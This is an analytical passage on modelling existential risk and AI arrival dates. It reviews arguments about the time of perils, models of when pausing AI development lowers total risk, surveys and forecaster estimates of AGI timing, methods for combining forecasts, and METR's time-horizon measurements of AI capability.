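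The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner makes a more careful argument. As people grow richer, extra consumption means less to them and they have more to lose, so they should spend a rising share of their income on safety. Under certain conditions, this drives the risk towards zero. Thorstad considers this the best of the three arguments but has several doubts. In Aschenbrenner's model, consumption causes the danger, while people who worry about AI and engineered pathogens think new technology does. Safety technology can also be dangerous, since equipment for deflecting asteroids away from the Earth could deflect them towards it. The result also holds only if the world divides its resources optimally, which governments rarely manage when the benefits go mostly to foreigners and future generations.

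The last argument is that settlements on other planets would survive a disaster on Earth. They would protect people from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord estimates the risk from all natural causes at 1 in 10,000 over the next century, compared with a total risk of 1 in 6. Like Arepo, Thorstad doubts that settlements would give much protection against a hostile AI.

Clancy offers some evidence for another way the period of risk could end without AI, which is that ordinary science may catch up with the dangers it creates. American funding for medical research roughly follows the number of deaths from each disease, and it can change quickly in a crisis. Funding for the national institute for infectious diseases grew unusually fast after AIDS appeared and again when people feared bioterrorism. There were also more clinical trials for covid-19 than the disease's expected death toll would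 predict.

The forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament also seem to expect some improvement without AI. Clancy adjusts their answers to cover only worlds without transformative AI or extinction from other causes. The domain experts' adjusted estimate of the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic that kills more than 1% of humanity falls from 0.41% in 2030–2050 to 0.13% in the following 50 years. The superforecasters' estimate falls from 0.06% to 0.05%.

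That does answer Thorstad, but only to a small extent. If science reduced total extinction risk by the same proportion as in the domain experts' forecast, from 20% a century to about 6%, a 10% cut in this century's risk would be worth only about 0.3v, because the remaining risk would still be high.

Thorstad leaves AI out of his argument. He says in a footnote that it might end the time of perils, for instance by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity that can manage the risks, but that the question is too difficult to settle in one paper. Someone who accepts his argument and still thinks reducing risk has astronomical value therefore probably has to believe that AI could make the world lastingly safe.

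### When nobody knows how long the danger will last

They don't have to be confident of it, though. Thorstad's N is a known number, whereas AI's arrival date is uncertain, and that makes a large difference. Suppose that at the end of each century in peril there is a constant chance q that the danger ends for good. Averaging Thorstad's formula over all possible lengths gives

fr(v + qV) / (r + q − rq).

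The average length is 1/q centuries. With the same 20% risk, a later risk of 0.01% and a 10% cut, the two versions compare as follows:

| Average length of the time of perils | Value of the cut if the length is known | Value if there is a constant chance of ending |
|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 160v | 167v |
| 5 centuries | 82v | 111v |
| 10 centuries | 27v | 71v |
| 20 centuries | 3v | 42v |
| 50 centuries | 0.1v | 19v |

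In the last row, the danger lasts fifty centuries on average in both versions. But in the uncertain version there is a 2% chance that it lasts only one century, and such early endings account for nearly all of the value. A modeller who enters only the average date for AI leaves out these early endings. The error is largest for people who think AI is very hard to build but aren't certain.

This weakens Thorstad's conclusion. A sceptic can find every argument for a short time of perils inconclusive and yet give such a period a 5% chance, and 5% of 160v is still 8v. To keep the value near fv, the sceptic must be almost sure that nothing, including AI, will bring lasting safety soon.

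The calculation makes two assumptions that favor AI. The first is that AI always ends the period of risk successfully. If its arrival killed everyone in half of cases, all the values in the right-hand column would fall by about half. The second is that the later risk stays at 0.01% a century over the whole period of interest. If AI turns out to be a useful tool that leaves the risk at 20%, the value returns to 0.1v however early AI arrives.

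### When does delaying AI lower the total risk?

In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022), Stephen McAleese treats the date of AI's arrival as something people could influence, whereas this report has so far treated it as something to forecast. He considers whether people should want superintelligence sooner or later.

McAleese guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had about a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. This guess lies between Ord's 10% for the century, which already allows for a large safety effort, and the 90% or more that he thinks possible without any safety work. McAleese supposes that each year of alignment research, which tries to make AI pursue the goals its developers intend, lowers the risk by about one percentage point. At that rate, the problem would take fifty years to solve.

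He weighs this against the other dangers that a safe superintelligence could prevent, using Ord's estimates of their size. Asteroids, nuclear war, climate change and the other state risks together add only about 0.003% a year, so a year's delay removes about 300 times as much risk as it adds. New technologies such as engineered pathogens pose a larger risk, about 8% for the century. If superintelligence came first, it could help humanity manage their arrival, which is a reason to hurry, but hurrying also leaves less time for alignment.

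His summary is that delay tends to reduce total risk if AI's risk is high compared with the sum of the others. That isn't quite the right test. If AI's risk were 50% and no amount of research could lower it, delay would only add other dangers. What counts is how fast AI's risk is falling. Let p be the chance that AI causes a catastrophe if it arrives now, c the amount by which a year's work reduces p, and μ the yearly risk from everything else. Let g be the share of that other risk that remains after AI arrives safely. For small yearly changes, delay lowers the total risk as long as

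c > μ(1 − g)(1 − p).

The last factor is included because going without AI's protection matters only in worlds where AI would have gone well. McAleese in effect sets g to zero and omits the last factor. If the 8% from new technologies is spread evenly over the century, μ is less than 0.1% a year, and his one percentage point easily passes the test. The margin depends on a guess about alignment research that nobody has been able to check.

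McAleese also writes that humanity could wait a thousand years without accumulating much state risk. But on his own assumption of steady progress, waiting would bring no further benefit after fifty years, and the other 950 would add about 3% of risk.

A model in which research has diminishing returns is more useful. Suppose the risk from AI, p, starts at 50% and research removes 2% of the remaining risk each year, which is one percentage point at first. If other dangers carry a 0.2% yearly risk and a safe AI would eliminate them, each further year of delay lowers total risk for about 85 years, until p has fallen to 9%. If the other dangers carry a 1% yearly risk, delay lowers total risk for about 20 years.

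If AI leaves the other dangers unchanged, g is 1 and the right-hand side of the condition is zero. Delay then adds no risk, because people would have faced those dangers anyway. If AI makes the other dangers worse, g is above 1 and delay helps even without any alignment progress. The usual argument for hurrying therefore applies only to AI that is powerful enough to protect people and is used to do so.

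Modelers should not assume that a year of delay reduces risk by the same amount whether AI is hard to build or people postpone it on purpose. McAleese expects alignment research to become more useful as superintelligence gets closer, because researchers will then know which techniques it is likely to use. Thirty extra years of not knowing how to build it may therefore remove much less risk than thirty years of research on nearly finished systems.

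### Danger per month and danger per advance

McAleese treats AI's own danger as a single event. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan spreads it over the period in which AI goes from fully automating software engineering to outperforming the best human experts at virtually every intellectual task. The monthly hazard is

[h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S),

where F is capability, and h and k set the state and step hazards as before. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both.

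Gan works out when a pause is worthwhile. Let m be the safety knowledge gained in a month, A the cumulative hazard still to come, and w the monthly state hazard of the system that exists during the pause. If development later resumes exactly where it left off, a pause lowers the total risk when

mA > w.

This is the same trade-off as in McAleese's analysis, with the danger from existing AI in place of nuclear war and pandemics. In Gan's main scenario, the full-speed transition takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. At the start, mA is about 0.119 and w about 0.002, so a pause is clearly worthwhile. By month 15.9, a pause is no longer worthwhile because the existing system has become dangerous and less hazard remains to be reduced.

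These figures are judgements, mostly taken from the AI Futures Project. The fall in risk from 75% to 40% under a particular twelve-month pause is an input, because Gan set the productivity of safety research to produce it. If the lab also moves its research computing power to safety during the pause, the modelled risk falls to 15%.

The best time to pause depends on how productive safety research becomes and how much of its early knowledge stays useful. If early knowledge fully protects later systems, it is best to pause at the start. If research becomes three times as productive over the period and half of the early knowledge goes out of date, it is best to start the pause in month 9.2.

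Slower progress can also increase the risk. If safety research achieves nothing, limiting the computing power for capability research lengthens the 18-month period to 30 months and raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because people spend longer with dangerous systems. Under the same assumption, a complete pause at the start lowers the chance by 4.7 points, because computing power keeps growing during the pause and the lab then gets through the most dangerous levels faster. That reduction requires step hazard to rise no more than in proportion to speed, which is open to doubt.

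Other catastrophes hardly matter on this timescale. A 0.2% yearly hazard is about 0.017% a month, compared with about 0.47% from AI at the start of Gan's scenario, half of it state hazard. Other catastrophes matter much more if AI progress stalls. If it stops for ten years just after AI automates software engineering, and safety research also achieves nothing, Gan's starting state hazard accumulates to a 25% chance of catastrophe from AI. If safety research continues at his assumed rate, the chance is under 3%. A stall is therefore not necessarily safe, and a modeller needs to specify what happens during it.

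### Clancy's exit from the present regime

Clancy leaves all of this out. He asks whether society should speed up science, which would make people richer and healthier but also let small groups engineer deadly viruses sooner. His model represents AI through the yearly probability of leaving the present epistemic regime. He uses that probability to interpret pandemic forecasts and to discount later effects.

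To interpret the forecasts, he estimates how likely the tournament's participants thought an exit was between 2023 and 2100. For transformative AI, he uses their forecasts of whether the world economy will ever grow by more than 15% in a year. The median was 2.75% among superforecasters and 25% among AI experts. He then adds the chance of extinction from AI and all other causes except engineered pathogens, which brings the totals to 3.65% for the superforecasters and 30.1% for the experts.

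He also calculates an upper bound by assuming that any non-biological catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity ends the regime. He thinks this overstates the chance. It raises the figures to 11.01% and 41.67%, neither of which is a forecast for AI alone.

For discounting, he uses a much higher rate of his own:

| Estimate | Chance of leaving by 2100 | Yearly chance | Years until even odds of having left |
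|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 3.65% | 0.05% | about 1,400 |
| Superforecasters, counting catastrophes | 11.01% | 0.15% | about 460 |
| Experts | 30.1% | 0.46% | about 150 |
| Experts, counting catastrophes | 41.67% | 0.70% | about 100 |
| Clancy's baseline | 79% | 2% | 34 |

The 2% consists of 1.6% for transformative AI, 0.08% for extinction from other causes and 0.3% for a major break in economic trends. He derives the 1.6% from a panel at Open Philanthropy, the funder he worked for, whose members put the chance of AGI by 2043 at between about 10% and 45%. At 1.6% a year, the chance of transformative AI by 2100 is 71%, nearly three times the experts' 25%. Part of the gap must arise because the panel was asked about AGI and the experts in the tournament were asked about explosive growth, and someone can easily expect AGI without expecting the economy to grow by 15% a year.

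A higher chance of exit discounts the benefits of science more than its harms, because the benefits take longer to arrive. In Clancy's model, the new biological danger begins in about fifteen years, when 74% of the original weight remains. He expects dangerous knowledge to cause harm as soon as someone at the frontier has it, while useful technology takes longer to spread around the world. Even so, in the version with his more realistic model of health, a dollar spent on science does 48 times as much good as giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year, using the experts' forecasts of pandemic deaths. The figure is 68 with the superforecasters' forecasts and 69 with no new biological danger.

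A constant 2% discount rate is a poor way to represent doubt about whether AI is hard to build. The AI part of that rate is 1.6% a year, which implies a 45% chance that transformative AI has not arrived after fifty years and a 20% chance after a hundred. If there is instead an even chance that AI is fairly easy and arrives at 3.2% a year, or so hard that it won't arrive in this period at all, the average yearly chance still starts at 1.6%, but the chance of no arrival is 60% after fifty years and 52% after a hundred. The longer the world goes without transformative AI, the more likely it is that AI is hard to build, so a user with this kind of doubt should let the discount rate fall over time. This gives the distant effects of science considerably more weight.

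### What happens after the exit

Clancy's adjustment of pandemic forecasts depends on an assumption about the world after AI. The experts' median probability of an engineered pandemic killing more than 1% of humanity by 2100 was 10.25%. Some may have given a low figure because they expected AI to change the world first. Clancy estimates the risk without that change by dividing the median by the probability that the present regime lasts until 2100, which gives 14.6%.

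The division is correct only if worlds that leave the regime by 2100 never have such a pandemic, even in the decades before they leave. If pandemics and exits both occur at constant rates, and pandemics become impossible only after the exit, the adjusted figure is about 12%. If AI doesn't change pandemic risk, the figure stays at 10.25%. If the worlds that leave have twice the pandemic risk of the others, it is 7.9%. So a modeller can't use the forecasts to estimate pandemic risk without AI until they have decided what effect the forecasters thought AI would have on pandemics.

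When he considers pandemics that cause extinction, Clancy drops his baseline assumption that policy makes no difference after the exit, since an extinct species never gets to see what AI would have brought. If an extra year of biological danger carries an extinction risk x, and the yearly chance of exit is e, the expected loss is

x × e/(e + x − ex) × the value of the world after the exit.

With e at 2% and the experts' x of about 0.023%, the middle factor is 0.99. It is still 0.69 if e is only 0.05%. The chance of exit therefore changes this loss little unless it is about as small as the extinction risk, but it greatly changes the benefits of science that Clancy weighs against the loss.

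The result now depends on the value of the world after the exit, which the baseline could ignore. With the experts' extinction risk, faster science does more harm than good if that value exceeds a threshold of 95 to 472 years of the present world's welfare, depending on the health model. With the superforecasters' much lower risk, the threshold is about 19,000 to 91,000 years. A future with today's population and 1% yearly income growth, discounted at 0.2% a year, is worth about 1,750 years. Faster science would therefore do more harm than good on the experts' figures, but not on the superforecasters', where the value is far below the threshold. If half of all exits ended in extinction, the value would fall to about 870 years, and both conclusions would hold.

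The formula omits the chance that the regime ends before the biological danger begins, which is 26% over fifteen years at Clancy's rate. The expected loss should therefore be about a quarter smaller, but only if AI would eliminate that danger.

Clancy also models the start of the danger separately from the chance of exit, although he expects AI to make biological weapons easier to develop. Rapid progress in AI would probably bring both the danger and the exit forward. A model that draws the arrival dates of AI and the biological danger independently will produce too many futures in which AI arrives early and the danger late, and too few in which people face both at once.

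## What surveys and forecasters say about when advanced AI arrives

Most of the models so far require the user to supply the date of AI's arrival. Nobody can measure that date in advance, so most users will start from the judgement of AI researchers and practised forecasters. Between late 2024 and October 2026, several groups estimated when AI would reach roughly human level or beyond, and their middle estimates range from 2028 to 2098. Much of that range arises because the groups define such AI differently.

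### Who gave which date

The Forecasting Research Institute keeps a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the panel's round from 20 April to 11 May 2026, which included an unusually precise question about AGI. Panelists estimated the chance that more than half of them will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists, and the year they would expect this if it happens at all. The question defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

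The median expert put the chance at 80%. If it happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

AI Impacts, a research group, surveys people who publish at leading AI conferences and in a leading journal. Its latest round dates from December 2024, but the results came out only in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article in Portfolio, summarises them. AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers, about 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after it removed people it had invited by mistake. They forecast when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive, meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast gives HLMI a 50% chance by 2042. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*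 (2024) reports the previous round, in which the combined forecast of 2,778 researchers was widely spread, with a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

People who work on the dangers of AI expect it sooner. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and existential risk estimated when there would be a 50% chance that machines could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, including physical ones. Their median answer was 2033. Half the answers fell between 2031 and 2036, and the full range was 2027 to 2045. Someone who thinks AGI is a century away is unlikely to make a career of AI safety, so this group was likely to give early dates.

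Forecasts on Metaculus have changed the most. Toby Ord's essay *Broad Timelines*, which the research group Forethought published in March 2026, reproduces a graph of the site's average forecast of the time left until AGI. That average fell from about 50 years to about five within five years. On 26 July 2026, Metaculus listed forecasts of August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system".

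The newest survey is a small online poll of 103 researchers, which the news outlet Cybernews ran in early October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. It defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. On that definition, 22.3% said AGI already exists, another 43.7% expected it within five years, and 3.9% thought it impossible. But 52.4% also said AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18% of respondents must think both that it needs one and that it already exists or will within five years.

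### How wording moves the date

AI Impacts also has respondents say when machines will be able to do every occupation, and this date has always been much later than the one for HLMI. In the first round, which *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports, 352 researchers together gave even odds of HLMI within 45 years and of full automation of labour within 122. The later rounds have the same pattern:

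| Round | Even odds of HLMI (every task) | Even odds for every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

This makes little sense, because an occupation is a bundle of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation too, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. According to Portfolio, the survey's organisers aren't sure why the gap is so large. Perhaps respondents picture separate pieces of work for a computer when they read "tasks", and a nurse or a judge when they read "occupations".

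A model would give very different results with the two dates. The 2024 answer for HLMI, even odds after 18 years, corresponds to a constant hazard of 3.9% a year and about a 5% chance of reaching 2100 without HLMI. The answer for occupations, even odds after 74 years, corresponds to a hazard of 0.9% a year and about a 50% chance of reaching 2100 before every occupation is automated. Such a large inconsistency suggests that many respondents have no settled view about the distant future.

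Wording can't explain all of the difference, though. The Forecasting Research Institute's threshold looks easier to meet than HLMI, since it excludes physical work, requires only nine-tenths of the tasks and allows machines to cost five times as much as people, yet the Institute's panel gave a later date. The requirement that most panelists agree may explain some of this, and the rest presumably comes from who answered and how the organisers combined the answers.

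It does matter who is asked. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at frontier AI companies. AI Impacts' sample probably contains too few company researchers, because their employers now publish less. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys of AI researchers may contain too many people who are optimistic about their own field. These two biases would push results in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger.

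### The threshold that matters for risk

The automation of every occupation is far too late a marker of danger from AI, because an AI could take control away from people or help someone design a pathogen before it could do every job. Cybernews's definition of AGI has the opposite problem. If the 22.3% are right that AGI already exists, it arrived without destroying civilisation or making it safe, so a catastrophe model that switched to a new set of risks at that point would have switched too early.

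Ord chooses his threshold with planning in mind, defining transformative AI as AI that is powerful enough to take over the world if misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. One critic objected that milestones like these could come years apart, and that people would argue for years about whether an AI "could" take over. Ord replied that a more precise milestone would need a second forecast to connect it to what matters. If the milestone were the automation of 99% of remote jobs, for example, the forecast would depend on how hard the last few jobs are to automate, including any reserved for humans for legal reasons.

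Ord is right about this for a catastrophe model, but his definition combines two events that a modeller may need to date separately. A hostile takeover might need only one system in one company, so the relevant date is when such a system becomes feasible. Protection against pandemics, or faster economic growth, requires people to put AI to use. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, estimates the delay between capability and use. For AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, he gives a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He gives only even odds that AI will be doing half of those jobs less than ten years after that. A model that uses a single date for both events will probably start AI's protective effects too early.

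AI could also change the risks before anyone agrees that it is AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. On average, the experts gave a 35% chance to the top two levels, which mean an impact at least comparable to agriculture's. Their median answers about AGI imply only about a 20% chance of it by 2039. An average and a median are not strictly comparable, but the gap suggests that some experts expect enormous change without AGI in the panel's sense.

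### From the panel's answer to a yearly hazard

A modeler can turn the panel's figures into a model input by multiplying each conditional probability by the 80% chance that the panel agrees on AGI this century. A 25% chance by 2039 becomes 20%, 50% by 2050 becomes 40%, and 75% by 2065 becomes 60%. The total reaches 80% by 2100, and the remaining 20% covers later or never.

If S is the chance that AGI has not yet arrived, the constant hazard that takes S from one value to another over n years is

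ln(S at the start / S at the end) / n.

Between 2026 and 2050, S falls from 1 to 0.6, so the hazard is ln(1/0.6)/24, or 2.1% a year. Between 2050 and 2100 it falls from 0.6 to 0.2, which gives ln(3)/50, or 2.2%. The quartiles allow a finer version:

| Period | Chance of agreed AGI by the end of it | Hazard per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026–2039 | 20% | 1.7% |
| 2039–2050 | 40% | 2.6% |
| 2050–2065 | 60% | 2.7% |
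| 2065–2100 | 80% | 2.0% |

A single rate of about 2.2% a year would be close enough for most purposes, given how uncertain the inputs are. For the superforecasters, the same method gives 2.4% a year up to 2047 and 2.1% afterwards.

The multiplication is only approximate, because the 80% and the 2050 are medians of answers to separate questions. Suppose three forecasters put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 95%, 80% and 40%, and the chance that it comes by 2050, if it comes before 2100, at 50%, 90% and 20% respectively. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the forecasters' individual chances of AGI by 2050 are 47.5%, 72% and 8%, with a median of 47.5% and a mean of 42.5%. Anyone with access to the individual answers should multiply each forecaster's two probabilities before combining the results. Neither the median nor the mean shows how much the forecasters disagree, with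 one at 72% and another at 8%.

The AGI figures are forecasts of what the panel will agree on. Experts may well argue for some years over whether a system qualifies, and the risks could change in the meantime. A similar issue arose in late 2025, when readers objected that an earlier report on this panel had presented guesses about which scenario panelists would later choose as probabilities of the scenarios themselves. The Institute corrected its wording.

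### When a conditional date goes in as an unconditional one

The panel's figures imply a 50% chance of AGI by about 2057. The easiest mistake is to use 2050 as that year, which gives a constant hazard of 2.9% a year and lowers the chance of reaching 2100 without AGI from 20% to 12%.

It is worse to enter the whole conditional distribution, with 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. This puts all of the probability before 2100, so the model excludes worlds in which AI is very hard to build, which Arepo particularly wanted a model to allow for. It also understates every other danger. The average number of years without AGI before 2100 falls from about 37 on the panel's full figures to about 28 on the conditional figures. If nuclear war and pandemics carry a constant yearly risk until AGI arrives and none afterwards, the mistake removes about a quarter of their contribution to the century's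 risk.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

The best-known test of long-range AI forecasts is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, whose pandemic forecasts Clancy used. Both its experts and its superforecasters greatly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025).

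On that result alone, a user who had trusted both groups equally should now trust the experts' view of AI nearly four times as much as the superforecasters' (8.6 divided by 2.3). It would be rash to go much further, because progress on one kind of test tends to come with progress on others, so several such misses would not be independent evidence. Solving olympiad problems is also very different from running a laboratory or a company.

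The 2026 panel may also be underestimating near-term progress. The experts' median forecast was that, by the end of the year, the best AI would complete 80% of software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the research group METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours on this measure. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, which covers an earlier round, had already used benchmark results to suggest that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

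Forecasters with very early dates have done better on this kind of question. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reviews an exercise in which participants' median date for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task was 2030. Their forecasts for 2025 were about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on public attention to AI. This record is some evidence for 2030, but someone can predict next year's benchmark scores well and still badly misjudge how much work remains after AI does well on them.

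Forecasters' past caution is a reason to put more probability on the next decade than the panel did, but not to move every date earlier. AI Impacts' date for HLMI moved 12 years earlier between 2022 and 2023 and another five in the following round, but it had hardly moved in the six years before 2022. Individual forecasters have moved their dates in both directions. Ord notes that since 2023 Daniel Kokotajlo, who is known for expecting AI soon, has moved his dates later, while Ege Erdil, who expects it to take longer, has moved his earlier. The record is much weaker evidence about the chance that AI will still be missing in 2100, because nobody has yet been able to check a forecast of that kind.

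### Ord's case for a broad distribution

Ord thinks most people should hold neither short nor long timelines. His median for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away. If the hazard is constant within each period, his figures correspond to an annual hazard of 3.5% until 2029, 6.5% from then until 2038, and 1.8% for the next 88 years. A modeller who kept only the median would use a constant annual hazard of 5.8%, which leaves a 0.3% chance that transformative AI has not arrived after 100 years, compared with Ord's 10%.

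Ord's main argument is that well-informed people have long disagreed, even though nearly all of them have changed their views as evidence came in. Someone with a narrow distribution must think it very unlikely that those who disagree see the matter more clearly, but Ord points out that among equals this happens half the time. The experts also draw on different fields, and no one person is well placed to judge all of their reasons.

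Ord adds that many individual experts are very unsure. Kokotajlo's median date for AI that at least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks is 2030, but his 80% interval runs from 2027 to after 2050. Ord also describes a collection of leading estimates from 2023 in which every 80% interval was at least 50 years wide.

The argument from disagreement applies only when forecasters are predicting the same event. Part of the gap between 2030 and 2098 exists because forecasters define advanced AI differently. A modeller who has chosen a threshold should convert the forecasts to it before combining them, which may narrow the range. It is still consistent with this argument to give less weight to a group with a poor record on AI questions. But a modeller would have to be nearly certain that everyone who expects advanced AI to arrive late is wrong to exclude those scenarios altogether.

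One reply to the essay accepts a broad distribution but argues that most people should concentrate on early arrival. This critic gives about a 25% chance that AI fully automates AI research within two and a half years, and 50% within five. The critic reasons that if AI comes soon, the world will still resemble today's, so it will be easier to plan for, and the danger will probably be greater. The critic also expects work aimed at early arrival to be more useful if AI comes late than work aimed at late arrival would be if AI comes early. Ord also favours some hedging against early arrival, but he thinks the people who already work on AI's dangers may be doing too much of this. New research fields and organisations take years to produce results. A book needs about five years to have an effect, and he puts the chance of transformative AI within that time at about 1 in 5.

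They disagree mainly about where effort does the most good, and a catastrophe model should keep that question separate from the timeline. The user enters the full distribution of dates, and the model calculates what a policy achieves for each date. If a policy has more leverage when AI arrives early, the results will already reflect that, so a user who also moves the timeline earlier for that reason counts it twice.

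### Combining forecasters

Half of the AI safety leaders gave a median between 2031 and 2036. That range reflects how much they disagree with one another but leaves out how unsure each of them is of their own answer, so the spread of medians is not a distribution of arrival dates. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, measured both kinds of uncertainty across all the questions that the Forecasting Research Institute had put to its panel by then, and found that each accounted for roughly half of the total variation. If the same holds for AI's arrival, a typical expert's own distribution has a standard deviation only about 70% as large as that of the whole group's combined distribution, so a modeller who copies one typical expert will be overconfident.

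The method of combining matters most for late dates. Suppose a user gives equal trust to two forecasters, one who expects AI at a hazard of 10% a year and one who expects it at 0.5%. Three ways of combining them give:

| Method | AI within 10 years | No AI after 74 years |
|---|---|---|
| Average the probabilities | 34% | 35% |
| Take the geometric mean of the odds | 23% | 4% |
| Average the hazards | 41% | 2% |

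Averaging the probabilities suits a user who thinks that one of the two forecasters is right but doesn't know which. The sceptic gives a 69% chance that AI still won't have arrived after 74 years, and the average keeps half of that. The geometric mean reduces it to almost nothing, because the other forecaster is nearly certain that AI will have arrived by then. Arepo and Grilo disagreed about the same choice, and here Grilo's ordinary mean is right, because a catastrophe model has to follow each possible world through time. Averaging the hazards is the easiest method to apply but the worst for the tail, because it replaces two very different worlds with one in which AI is moderately hard to build.

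Surveys add another source of error because respondents don't supply whole curves. Each respondent to AI Impacts' surveys gives three points, which pair a year with a probability. Analysts then fit a curve to each person's points and combine the curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps require judgement. AI Impacts averages the fitted curves (*2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023), which preserves the sceptics' share of the probability. But three points can't determine the curve beyond the last of them, so the far end of the result depends heavily on the type of curve the analyst chose.

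### A separate estimate for the tail

The panel's 20% for "later or never" has the same weakness. If the chance of AGI arriving stays at 2.0% a year after 2100, fewer than 3% of worlds still lack it in 2200. If the 20% consists of worlds in which nobody ever builds AGI, 20% still lack it in 2200. In a model that runs to 2600, the first case adds an average of about 10 years of exposure to other dangers after 2100, and the second adds 100. The panel's answers fit both cases, so the model's user has to choose between them.

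The user can start by listing the reasons AGI might not have arrived by 2100, since each belongs in a different part of the model. AGI may be too hard to build, or governments may have stopped people from building it. Powerful AI may exist without most panelists agreeing that it counts as AGI. Or a nuclear war or pandemic may have come first. The hazard might rise again if a ban lapsed, for example, while decades of failed attempts would be a reason to lower it. Alexander bases his estimate for dates after 2045 partly on the chance that he is "fundamentally wrong about everything", which can't be calculated by extrapolating from his earlier dates.

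A catastrophe model already simulates collapses that happen before AGI, so a forecast that also allows for them needs adjusting. Suppose the panelists had in mind a 0.2% yearly chance of a collapse that prevents AGI. The constant AGI hazard that fits their 80% chance of AGI by 2100 is then 2.5% a year instead of 2.2%, and the chance of reaching 2100 without AGI if no collapse occurs is 16% instead of 20%. A user who enters the 20% unchanged counts some collapses twice. AI Impacts tells respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, so its dates don't need this correction.

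## What measured trends say about how hard advanced AI is to build

Some forecasters measure how capable AI is and how fast it is improving, choose a threshold, and calculate when AI will cross it if the trend continues. These forecasts are easier to check than survey answers about when advanced AI will arrive, but nobody can measure the threshold in advance, and for some measures it affects the forecast date as much as the speed of improvement does.

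### METR's time horizon

METR measures what an AI model can do by its 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half of the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the measure and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

METR pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and runs each model several times on the same tasks. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, it then fits a curve that relates success to the logarithm of human time. The curve can be written as

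chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^β),

where t is the time a person needs, H is the 50% horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

A model with a two-hour time horizon succeeds at about half of two-hour tasks, but its chance of success varies from task to task. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks near its horizon and always failed on another third. Task length is the time the task would take a person new to the project. An experienced employee would often be faster, so an eight-hour horizon is less than a day of that employee's work.

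METR (2026) revised its task set in January and estimated time horizons of 3.5 minutes for an early GPT-4, 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. In May it estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks.

The doubling time depends on where the trend starts. In January it was 196 days for the period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. It also depends on the tasks, since the old set had given 165 days rather than 131 for the period since 2023. METR believes the new tasks came from a slightly different range of difficulty. Forecasters now often use a figure of four months, which lies between the January estimates for the periods since 2023 and since 2024.

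The trend is less reliable beyond 16 hours. METR's January set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them, and the other times were estimates. Longer tasks take a lot of work to add, since timing two specialists on each of fifty 32-hour tasks takes 3,200 hours. A model that succeeds on nearly every task also has few failures, which makes its limit hard to locate.

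Equal multiples of the horizon may not be equally difficult either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without making that assumption. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, so raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time. This gives some support to counting doublings above half an hour, but only up to the length of the longest tasks studied.

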